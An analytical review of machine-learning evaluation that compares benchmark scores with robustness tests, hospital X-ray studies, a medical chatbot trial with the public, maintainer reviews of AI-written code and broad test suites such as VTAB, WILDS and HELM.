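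In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) found the same thing in several fields and named it underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. The data determine how the model behaves on familiar inputs, but much of its behavior on other inputs depends on chance details of training.

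In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different random seeds. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged about 20% with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, so their accuracy differed far more. Choosing the copy with the best standard score would have been a poor way to find one that performs well on pixelated images.

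This makes it harder to interpret any stress test that uses one trained network per method, including MNIST-C. Some of the differences in the table above could come from the seed. The seed probably doesn't fully explain the gap between a capsule network's 16% on fog and 92%, but it may well explain the smaller differences. Checking this would require training each method repeatedly with different seeds.

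### School problems with new numbers

An easy way to vary a test item for a language model is to keep the problem and change the details. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 problems from the school mathematics test GSM8K into templates, with slots for the names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. A model that has learned to solve a problem should be able to solve every version of it, whether Sophie has 31 blocks or 46.

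Many of the smaller models did somewhat worse on the new versions, but the strongest barely did. GPT-4o scored about 95% on GSM8K and 94.9% on the templates. Mirzadeh and colleagues also stressed how much scores varied across the 50 versions of the test. For some models, the best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. But each version has only 100 questions, so a model with a true accuracy of 79% would have a standard error of about four points on each, and the highest and lowest of 50 such scores would typically be some 18 points apart by chance. That figure is a little too large because it treats the questions as equally hard, but chance is still enough to explain the observed gaps.

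Changes to the structure of the problem lowered scores more. Adding two steps reduced GPT-4o's score to 88%, and adding one irrelevant remark reduced it to 63%. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Irrelevant remarks lowered the score of even OpenAI's o1-preview, the newest reasoning model in the study, from about 95% to 77%.

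This last result may not show a failure of reasoning. School problems rarely include irrelevant details, so a model or a pupil might reasonably treat the kiwis' small size as relevant. The study did not test people on the altered problems, and they might have lost some points too.

More recent models still lose accuracy when the form of a familiar test changes. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that changing the surface form of MMLU questions lowered six models' accuracy by an average of 7.0 points, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. It attributes much of this drop to contamination, which it found in 13.8% of the questions under a strict rule. If the whole drop came from those questions, the models would have had to go from right to wrong answers on about half of them. That is possible, but the rule may miss some contaminated questions, and rewording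 can also change what a question asks, particularly in law, where the answer often depends on the exact words.

### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), which tested 18 current models on questions that most people find easy, in contrast to the expert questions in Humanity's Last Exam. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front mugs have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

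Humanity's First Exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, covering 20 kinds of ability. Each family consists of a seed prompt and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Only 112 prompts are public, which should limit contamination.

The main score is called family pass^4. A model earns credit for a family only if it gets all 16 answers right, four attempts at each of the four prompts. If $y_{fjr}$ is 1 when attempt $r$ at prompt $j$ of family $f$ is right and 0 when it is wrong, then

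$$\text{family pass}^4 = \frac{1}{136}\sum_{f=1}^{136}\ \prod_{j=1}^{4}\prod_{r=1}^{4} y_{fjr}.$$

The team sampled each prompt six times, leaving open which four attempts should count. The exam builds on the work of Yao and colleagues (2024), who introduced pass^k and average over every possible choice. Under that rule, a prompt with $c$ right answers out of six contributes a factor of $\binom{c}{4}/\binom{6}{4}$. This is 1 for six right answers, a third for five, a fifteenth for four and zero for fewer. A model that gets one of a family's 24 answers wrong therefore loses two thirds of the credit for that family.

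The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single attempt. On family pass@4, the lenient counterpart, which asks only for success within four attempts, they all scored 100%. On family pass^4 they averaged 85.8%:

| Model | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (the best of the 18) | 92.4% |
| Average of the top five | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (the lowest of the top five) | 80.5% |
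| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% |
| Weakest model tested | 18.6% |

The stricter rule also helps the exam distinguish between models. On single attempts, the exam would be close to saturated at release, with the top five models within about two points of each other, a difference that 544 prompts can barely resolve. On family pass^4, those five are spread over 12 points, and the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon is nearly three standard errors, even without a paired test.

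### How much of the drop is arithmetic

Getting 16 answers right in a row is harder than getting one right, for anyone. If every answer had the same chance $p$ of being right, independently of the others, a model would clear a family with probability $p^{16}$:

$$0.96^{16} \approx 0.52, \qquad 0.97^{16} \approx 0.61, \qquad 0.98^{16} \approx 0.72.$$

If errors were independent, the top five models would have scored between 52% and 72%, but they averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra, which was right on 97.8% of single attempts, would have scored 70% but scored 92.4%. The models are much more consistent than independent errors would imply, which is somewhat at odds with Kelly and colleagues' claim that high single-attempt accuracy masks reliability deficits.

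The explanation must be that the errors cluster. Suppose a model never fails on 85% of the families, and on the other 15% it gives the wrong answer one time in five. Its single-attempt score is then

$$0.85 \times 1 + 0.15 \times 0.8 = 97\%,$$

and its family pass^4 is

$$0.85 \times 1 + 0.15 \times 0.8^{16} \approx 85.4\%.$$

But its chance of solving each prompt in a family within four attempts averages about 99.9%. These figures almost exactly match the reported ones. The real distribution is surely messier, but it must be roughly like this, with the best models nearly perfect on most families and capable but unreliable on a minority.

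Whether a user is better off with this model than with one that scores 97% on every kind of step depends on the task. Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that small error rates compound over many steps. At 97% per step with independent errors, a task of 23 steps fails more often than not. The hypothetical model above could do 23 steps of a kind it has mastered without trouble, but it would fail more often than not on a task with four steps of a weak kind. The user would need to know which kind of step the task involves, which the average doesn't show.

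The tasks that models do worst on are mostly visual. Errors of visual perception account for 73% of all wrong answers. The largest groups, according to Rojas, are misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). Visual errors dominate partly because 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) contain images, but an image prompt still produced roughly twice as many errors as a text prompt. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual errors than with errors on text and symbols. This would make sense if the models misread the picture at the start and then reasoned correctly from that misreading.

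### How the prompts got in

The exam does not measure how often models fail at easy questions in general, because its seed prompts were selected for having produced failures. Kelly and colleagues ran each candidate seed prompt four times on each of five models from the first half of 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. They also required that the task be simple and relatable, and that a failure have "shock value", meaning that it would look absurd in such a capable model.

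Suppose one easy question in a hundred would get through the filter, and models never failed the other 99. A 3% error rate on the exam would then correspond to 0.03% in ordinary use. Nobody knows what share of easy questions would really get through. The result shows that these failures exist in the best models available and persist when the prompt changes slightly, but it doesn't show how common they are.

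The filter is looser than it may appear, though. Even if all five models were 97% reliable on a prompt, there would be a 46% chance of at least one error in 20 answers, so some prompts probably got in because of a single unlucky attempt. The leading models on the exam are also newer than the panel that chose the prompts. They are tested on prompts that earlier models failed, some of which they still fail, and a filter built on the newest models would presumably have given them lower scores. The panel may also have affected the ranking. Two of its five models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so if new models share their predecessors' weaknesses, OpenAI's had a slight advantage.

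The prompts are easy for people only in the sense that most people get them right. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters had to answer each seed prompt correctly, and that raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models did better than that. People with independent errors at this rate would clear only about 21% of families. The true figure would be higher, because human errors surely cluster too and some will have been carelessness. But nobody had the raters answer 16 times, so the exam has no human baseline for its main score.

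### Does robustness come with mastery?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that once a model has mastered a task, robustness follows without separate effort. They took 100 items from each of six datasets, from film reviews (IMDB) to graduate-level science (GPQA), and ran nine openly available models on every item in 24 ways. They paraphrased the prompt, changed its worked examples, varied the randomness of the output or added meaningless characters. They counted an item as robust if the model gave equivalent answers all 24 times.

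Robustness rose with accuracy, which explained 92.4% of its variance across models and datasets. All nine models scored between 95% and 97% on IMDB and were robust on 81% to 94% of the reviews. Some connection is unavoidable, since a model that is always right is also always consistent. The team therefore compared the results with the robustness expected if errors were independent, which for IMDB is only 33% to 54%.

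These numbers resemble those in Humanity's First Exam. In both studies, models with about 97% accuracy fully passed between 80% and 94% of the items or families, far more than they would have if their errors were independent. The two tests differ in too many ways for the match to mean much in itself, but the two groups measured much the same pattern of clustered errors and drew opposite conclusions from it. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues see robustness because they compare the result with what independent errors would produce, while Kelly and colleagues see a deficit because they compare it with 100%. Which comparison is appropriate depends on the use. If a model sorts film reviews for a marketing department, an occasional answer that changes with the phrasing does little harm. It is harder to accept the further suggestion that models are ready for deployment on mastered tasks in general, since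 up to a fifth of the reviews got more than one answer.

Beating independence is also easy, because items differ in difficulty and errors will cluster on the hard ones in any model, robust or not. And the measure counts a repeated wrong answer as robust. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial tables that the study takes from another benchmark, models were right about 40% of the time and robust about 50% of the time.

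Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested only changes that preserve the meaning of the prompt, so much of the other evidence falls outside the claim as they define it. HANS pairs are new sentences, fog changes the image, and new numbers in a mathematics problem change the answer. A model can be completely stable under rephrasing and still wrongly infer "The doctor paid the actor" from "The doctor was paid by the actor."

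Two studies that used MMLU reached opposite conclusions about contamination. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that no type of rephrasing was systematically harder and took this as a sign of little contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* found a clear average drop in performance and took this as a sign of a lot. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used 100 MMLU questions and mostly light changes, such as replacing spaces with tabs, so they could have missed an effect that appears only with thorough rewording. They also left out closed models because of the cost.

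A second conflict concerns progress over time. If robustness follows performance, it should increase as models improve. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, which tests AI agents on multi-step tasks, finds that over 24 months accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly, and barely at all on open-ended tasks. Its definition of reliability is broader than robustness and covers, for example, whether an agent's confidence matches its accuracy. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also say their conclusion may not extend to settings such as tool use. So both findings could be right if models become robust early on short questions but late, or never, on long tasks.

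The advice to pay less attention to measuring robustness is the weakest part of the argument, and the study's own data count against it. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within one point of each other in accuracy, which gave no reason to choose one over the other. But the larger model was robust on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%, a gap of more than three standard errors. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) also provides evidence against the advice, from a test that is far from saturated. Each model answered 161 questions about scientific images three times. The models solved similar numbers of tasks at least once, but the top scorers were far more consistent.

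## Systems in use: patients, hospitals and software projects

HANS and MNIST-C were designed to expose faults in models. Such faults matter most when people rely on a system, and a few studies have examined systems with good test scores in conditions close to real use: X-rays from another hospital, conversations with the public, and changes to working software.

Researchers tend to examine a system in use when they suspect a problem, so readers cannot infer from the published cases how often a good score misleads. Conditions in use also differ from test conditions in several ways at once, and few studies separate the effects of these differences. The cases below are mainly evidence about narrow coverage, because most of the tests involved were not saturated.

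### Pneumonia at three hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University. They trained neural networks on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. They tested each network on new patients from the same source and on patients from elsewhere, using the Indiana X-rays only for testing.

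Their measure was the AUC, the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect network scores 1.

| Training X-rays | Same source | Other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

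Three of the five drops were statistically significant. The exceptions were the two single-hospital networks at Indiana, where only 39 X-rays showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

Most of the apparently best result, the AUC of 0.931, has little to do with lungs. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets an AUC of 0.861, because in roughly three quarters of the possible pairs of a sick and a healthy patient, the sick one comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, and the rule ranks all of those pairs correctly. A network can easily learn this rule. Zech and colleagues trained one to recognise the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two hospitals, helped by clues such as a metal token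 that technicians place in the corner of the picture.

The network trained on both hospitals had AUCs of 0.805 and 0.733 when tested on each separately, about the same as the single-hospital networks. At Indiana it did better than either of them, though the margins of error overlap. So the problem was more with the score than with the network.

To test their explanation, Zech and colleagues drew training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When 5% of patients at both hospitals had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on new X-rays from the two hospitals and 0.641 on those from Indiana. The network had learned a shortcut that raised its score on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on but not on those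 from Indiana.

The problem persists even when a model is trained and tested at a single hospital. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart every time. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the type of scanner was a clue to the diagnosis.

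### Treated and untreated lungs

A diagnostic label can also group together cases that differ greatly in their importance to doctors. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network that reproduced a well-known model trained on the NIH X-rays. Its AUC for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) was 0.87, in line with the published result.

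A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat pneumothorax. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated.

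The three figures are slightly inconsistent. If both groups had the same comparison images, the overall AUC would be $0.8 \times 0.94 + 0.2 \times 0.77 \approx 0.91$, not 0.87, so at least one figure must come from a different set of images or contain an error. The discrepancy hardly affects the main finding, since the gap between the groups is 17 points.

Another of their examples was close to saturated. A network for detecting hip fractures in real patients' X-rays had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of 643 fractures. But it found only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures (those in the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of the 38 fractures that a radiologist had classed as subtle. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the total but about seven of the twelve that the network missed.

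Poor performance on a subgroup is not always dangerous. A third network, tested on X-rays of limbs, did much worse on worn joints (0.76) than on abnormal images overall (0.91). Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that this matters, because worn joints are rarely an urgent or surprising finding. All these results come from stored X-rays, so they don't show harm to any patient.

Finding such groups without a radiologist is still difficult. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried grouping images automatically by the network's internal representation of them. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where 17% of the images in the high-error group showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group, but it failed on the limb X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that this approach can fail because networks learn during training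 to ignore irrelevant variation, including some that an auditor needs to see. Hospital records are not enough either. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the groups on which models fail do not always match the information that developers have about patients.

### Chatbots and the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on medical advice led by Bean, who also led the survey of language-model benchmarks. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Each of 1,298 people in the UK imagined being the patient in one or two scenarios. They chose a level of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that they based this choice on.

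The researchers assigned each person at random to one of three language models or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 responses. The models also answered the same questions alone, with the full scenario in front of them:

| Model | Right service, alone | Relevant condition, alone | Relevant condition mentioned in conversation |
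|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

People using a model named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. All the groups chose the right service about equally often, 43% of the time overall. The models were also mediocre at choosing a service when they worked alone, so the steep drop in performance between models alone and people using them was in naming conditions.

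The success rate fell in two stages, from about 95% to 69% during the conversation and then to less than 35% in the final answer. Part of the first drop came from missing information. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read, the person's first message left out important details, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. When two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

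The second drop came from people failing to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were right. The conditions that people finally listed were right only slightly more often.

The scoring rule may exaggerate the gap. It counted an answer as right if any listed condition was relevant, which favours long lists, and people named only 1.33 conditions on average. The rule does not explain why the control group did better than the people with a model, though, since both groups were scored the same way.

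Existing benchmarks would not have predicted the result. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a medical licensing benchmark. The models mostly passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. The MedQA scores were largely uncorrelated with people's results, although some scenarios had only six or ten matching questions, which would make a real correlation hard to detect. Tests in which a language model played the patient were not much better predictors. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

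The likely cause is a gap in coverage, because a licensing question contains the facts needed to answer it, whereas a patient has to work out which facts to mention. Licensing questions are also now nearly saturated. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that a Gemini model got 97.4% of them right. Even a perfect score would not show whether a model can get the relevant facts from a patient.

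### Newer medical chatbots

The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and its models are far behind current ones. Nobody seems to have repeated it with newer models and untrained users. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) still relies on it, and examines whether common assistants interview the user before giving advice. Doctors depend heavily on such interviews. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and interviewing the patient matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

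Tests of newer systems have mostly used written cases. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, by Ramaswamy and colleagues, evaluates the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Across 960 responses to variations of 60 cases, the tool recognised classic emergencies such as strokes but gave advice that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies.

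Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that this test made the model choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. They gave five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, 17 scenarios both in that format and as messages like those a patient might write, and they attribute the failures to the format. If they are right, an exam can understate as well as overstate how well a model would perform in use. But the difficulty in the 2024 experiment was that untrained people decided for themselves what to mention, and the patient-style messages in this study were not produced that way.

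*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised all five emergencies in a set of ten simulated cases. With only five emergencies, the true rate of missed emergencies could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

A recent study tested how a chatbot interviews real patients, which medical licensing questions don't cover. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the preset safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six. By the rule of three, up to about 3% of such conversations could still need stopping. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital. It had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot helped.

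### Code that passes its tests

In a real software project, code that passes the automatic tests also needs approval from a maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts. METR, a research organisation that studies what AI systems can do on their own, has compared these two standards twice.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's researchers then read 15 of its solutions and judged that none was ready to merge into the project without changes. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so this is a very small sample. The researchers estimated that those four needed another 26 minutes of work on average, while the tasks had taken people an average of 1.3 hours. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation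 or formatting.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by AI. Five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the changes, which covered 95 tasks. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

On average, the models passed the benchmark's tests on 56% of the tasks, but the maintainers would have merged their code on only about 21%. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. After adjusting for this, METR found a gap of 24 points between the test and merge rates. With so few human-written changes, the 68% could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. At 55%, the gap would still be about 18 points.

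Although the changes had passed the tests, the maintainers rejected some for poor style and others because they failed to solve the problem or broke other code. OpenAI also found in its audits that correct code can fail the tests.

SWE-bench Verified was not saturated for these models, so the gap comes from its scoring rule, which leaves out part of the job. METR does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models.

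Some of the progress on the benchmark carried over. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much more code accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score (standard error 5.5). When only models that were the best available at their release are counted, the difference was 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), so it's unclear whether the gap was widening.

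Cognition's FrontierCode, released in June 2026, scores code by the maintainers' standard. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at the time, scored 13.4% on the hardest part, according to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a software vendor's account. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, but on a new version of the benchmark, so the two scores don't measure progress. They also don't update METR's result, which compared the same code under both standards.

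Even an acceptable change may not save anyone time. In a 2025 randomised trial, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they used AI tools. At the time, the best models could solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. The trial's result is now old, and METR had to redesign a second study in February 2026 because wider AI use was distorting its sample. In a survey it published in May, 349 technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though METR has doubts about the size of these estimates.

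### Cases where performance carried over

Unlike the participants in the experiment with the public, medical students in another trial did benefit from the models' medical knowledge. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial that randomly assigned 68 students to diagnose set cases with or without a language model. Students with a model got the main diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got it right and none of the others did.

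The students probably knew better than the public which details to give the model and which of its suggestions to believe. But the two studies also used different cases, so comparing them doesn't show how much the students' training mattered. There were 34 students in each group and only a few cases, so the size of the benefit could be quite different for other diseases. None of the students had a real patient to question.

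Medical-imaging models sometimes score higher on outside data. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology* describes a pneumonia model whose AUC was 5 to 11% higher on X-rays from the World Health Organization than on X-rays from the study that supplied its training data. The researchers traced the improvement to the labels, because human readers had agreed on more of the outside images. A score on outside data depends on how clear the cases are, so a higher score does not prove that the model will do well on unclear ones.

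Rankings can carry over to new data even when scores do not. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* tested four common types of network on a public dataset of children's X-rays, and then on more carefully diagnosed images from another hospital. The average F1 score fell by up to 0.19, but the same network came first on both. A hospital that relied on the public results would have chosen the best of the four networks but overestimated its performance.

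## Broad and demanding test suites: what they reveal and what they cost

Trials with patients or software maintainers are slow, and each one covers a single use. Researchers can look for problems earlier and more cheaply by running a method on tests that span several kinds of task. A broad suite may reveal that a method fails on a kind of task its developers never tried. Difficult tests are useful too, because easy ones soon stop separating good methods from better ones.

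Suppose two models take four tests, with these scores in percent:

| Model | Digits | Photographs | Speech | Text | Image tests only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 97 | 60 | 55 | 97.5 | 77.5 |
| B | 95 | 94 | 75 | 70 | 94.5 | 83.5 |

A developer who tests only on images will choose A. If each test has 10,000 items, A's lead on each image test is more than ten standard errors, so a larger image test would only make the developer more confident in that choice. Across all four tests combined, B is ahead by six points. A is still the better choice for reading digits, but probably a poor one for a general-purpose product.

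The plain average favours B partly because scores near 100% leave no room for big leads. In terms of errors, B makes two and a half times as many as A on digits and twice as many on photographs, while A makes about one and a half times as many as B on speech and text. If the organisers use the geometric mean of the error rates, where lower is better, A wins:

$$\text{A: } \sqrt[4]{2 \times 3 \times 40 \times 45} \approx 10.2, \qquad \text{B: } \sqrt[4]{5 \times 6 \times 25 \times 30} \approx 12.2.$$

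Counting the tests each model won gives a tie. The wider tests show that A is weak on speech and text under any scoring rule, but which model comes first depends on the rule.

### What wider tests found

The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB) extended image testing beyond ordinary photographs. Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*, wanted to cover tasks that a person can solve by sight alone, and picked 19 by hand. Seven use everyday pictures, four use medical or satellite images, and eight involve the structure of a scene, such as counting objects or estimating their distance. The team turned every task into classification so that one program could run them all. In the main version, a method gets 1,000 labelled images per task and must not have trained on any of the test tasks beforehand.

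At the time, vision researchers usually started from a network that had already learned to classify ImageNet. VTAB showed where this helped (accuracy in percent, after extensive tuning):

| Task | Network with no earlier training | Network trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Breeds of cat and dog | 48.0 | 90.4 |
| Satellite scenes (Resisc45) | 59.5 | 82.0 |
| Tumours in tissue images | 77.0 | 80.2 |
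| Distance to simple shapes | 59.2 | 58.3 |
| Height of the camera angle | 79.1 | 57.8 |

With 1,000 training images per task, ImageNet pretraining nearly doubled accuracy at recognising pets but lowered accuracy at identifying camera angles by 21 points. A plausible reason is that a network learns from ImageNet to recognise a cat from any angle, and so to ignore the angle. With the full training data, the pretrained network was more accurate on camera angles too (98.5% to 94.0%), so its weakness is in learning that task from few examples.

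*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) kept the tasks realistic and changed where the data came from. Its ten datasets, assembled with specialists, have natural divisions, such as hospitals, wildlife cameras or countries. A network that detected tumours in tissue slides was 93.2% accurate on data from the hospitals used in training but 70.3% accurate on data from a new one. Another, which flagged toxic online comments, was 92.2% accurate on average but only 56.0% accurate on the demographic group where it did worst.

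A drop like the one at the new hospital could also mean that the new slides are harder. Koh and colleagues checked for this where they had enough data, by adding some images from the new places to the training set and testing on the same places. For a network that finds heads of wheat in field photographs, accuracy was 63.3% with these images and 49.6% without them, so most or all of that gap comes from unfamiliarity. The hospital figures do not include this check.

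Koh and colleagues also tried three existing training methods meant to help networks cope with changes in the data. On nine of the ten datasets, none beat ordinary training by more than two points, and they often did worse. On the tenth, the comments dataset, one method raised accuracy on the worst group from 56% to 70%.

Most test suites for language models grew by adding tasks. BIG-bench (2022), for example, collected more than 200 tasks from researchers. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) instead started with a taxonomy of what people might want from a language model, chose part of it to test, and listed what they left out, including every language except English. HELM has 16 core scenarios and seven kinds of measurement, including accuracy, robustness, fairness and efficiency. The team tested 98 of the 112 possible combinations.

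One of HELM's main findings was that language models had rarely been tested on the same tasks. Previously, the average model had results on 17.9% of the core scenarios, and two prominent models, T5 and an early Anthropic model, had no dataset in common. Liang and colleagues ran 30 models under the same conditions and raised the figure to 96%. They also found failures that accuracy scores alone did not show. The third most accurate model on questions about stories fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when they altered the text, for instance by adding typing errors. Their robustness score counts the worst result across several altered versions of each question, so some drop is inevitable, but a drop of 34 points is large.

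### A current example

*MMDG-Bench*, from 2026, tests multimodal domain generalisation. In this field, researchers train a network on several kinds of signal, such as video and sound, and test it in conditions it has not met. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, noticed that most earlier work had tested only the recognition of human actions in video. They added the diagnosis of faults in motors and the detection of positive or negative sentiment, gave all nine methods the same tuning budget, and trained 7,402 networks. These are some of the average accuracies:

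| Method | Kitchen actions (video and sound) | Motor faults | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.8 | 69.9 | 65.6 |
| MBCD | 64.9 | 69.1 | 62.3 |
| GMP | 62.6 | 77.5 | 62.4 |
| MOOSA | 63.8 | 78.2 | 66.6 |
| Training in the test conditions | 71.1 | 99.9 | 75.2 |

MBCD was the best of the nine on kitchen actions and the worst on motor faults. A paper that tested it only on action recognition would have misled readers about its performance, even though that task is far from saturated.

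The motor faults are a good example of the opposite. A network trained under the same operating conditions as the test gets 99.9% right, so the task would look solved on an ordinary split of the data. When the test conditions are not in the training data, the best method gets 78.2%.

Dong and colleagues conclude that the specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ordinary training, which slightly understates the gains from some of them. In the main experiments, which used training data from several sources, three of the eight specialised methods beat ordinary training on all ten average accuracies (four combinations of signals on each of two action datasets, plus one each for faults and sentiment). MOOSA, which Dong helped to develop, gained between 1 and 8 points. The broader result, that no method is best everywhere, is better supported.

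### The benchmark lottery

When different methods win on different tasks, the choice of tasks strongly affects which method looks best. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) measured this in *The Benchmark Lottery* by re-ranking more than 55 language models on every combination of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. The 70 possible combinations of four tasks produced six different winners and nearly 60 different orderings of the top three.

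Many of these models were variants of one design and were probably close to tied, so sampling noise alone would have produced several winners. The evidence from image tasks is stronger because those tasks differ more. When Dehghani and colleagues ranked 32 models on VTAB, a different model won each of its three groups of tasks, and on some individual tasks the models with higher overall scores tended to do worse. In the Long Range Arena, a suite for models that handle long inputs, the model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five tasks for which they list separate results.

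A single task can decide which of two models ranks higher when their averages are close. In VTAB's extensively tuned results, an ImageNet network also trained to predict how far an image had been rotated averaged 71.5%, against 71.2% for the plain ImageNet network. Its lead depended on one of the 19 tasks, counting shapes, where it scored 17.4 points higher. Without that task, the plain network would have led by 0.7 points.

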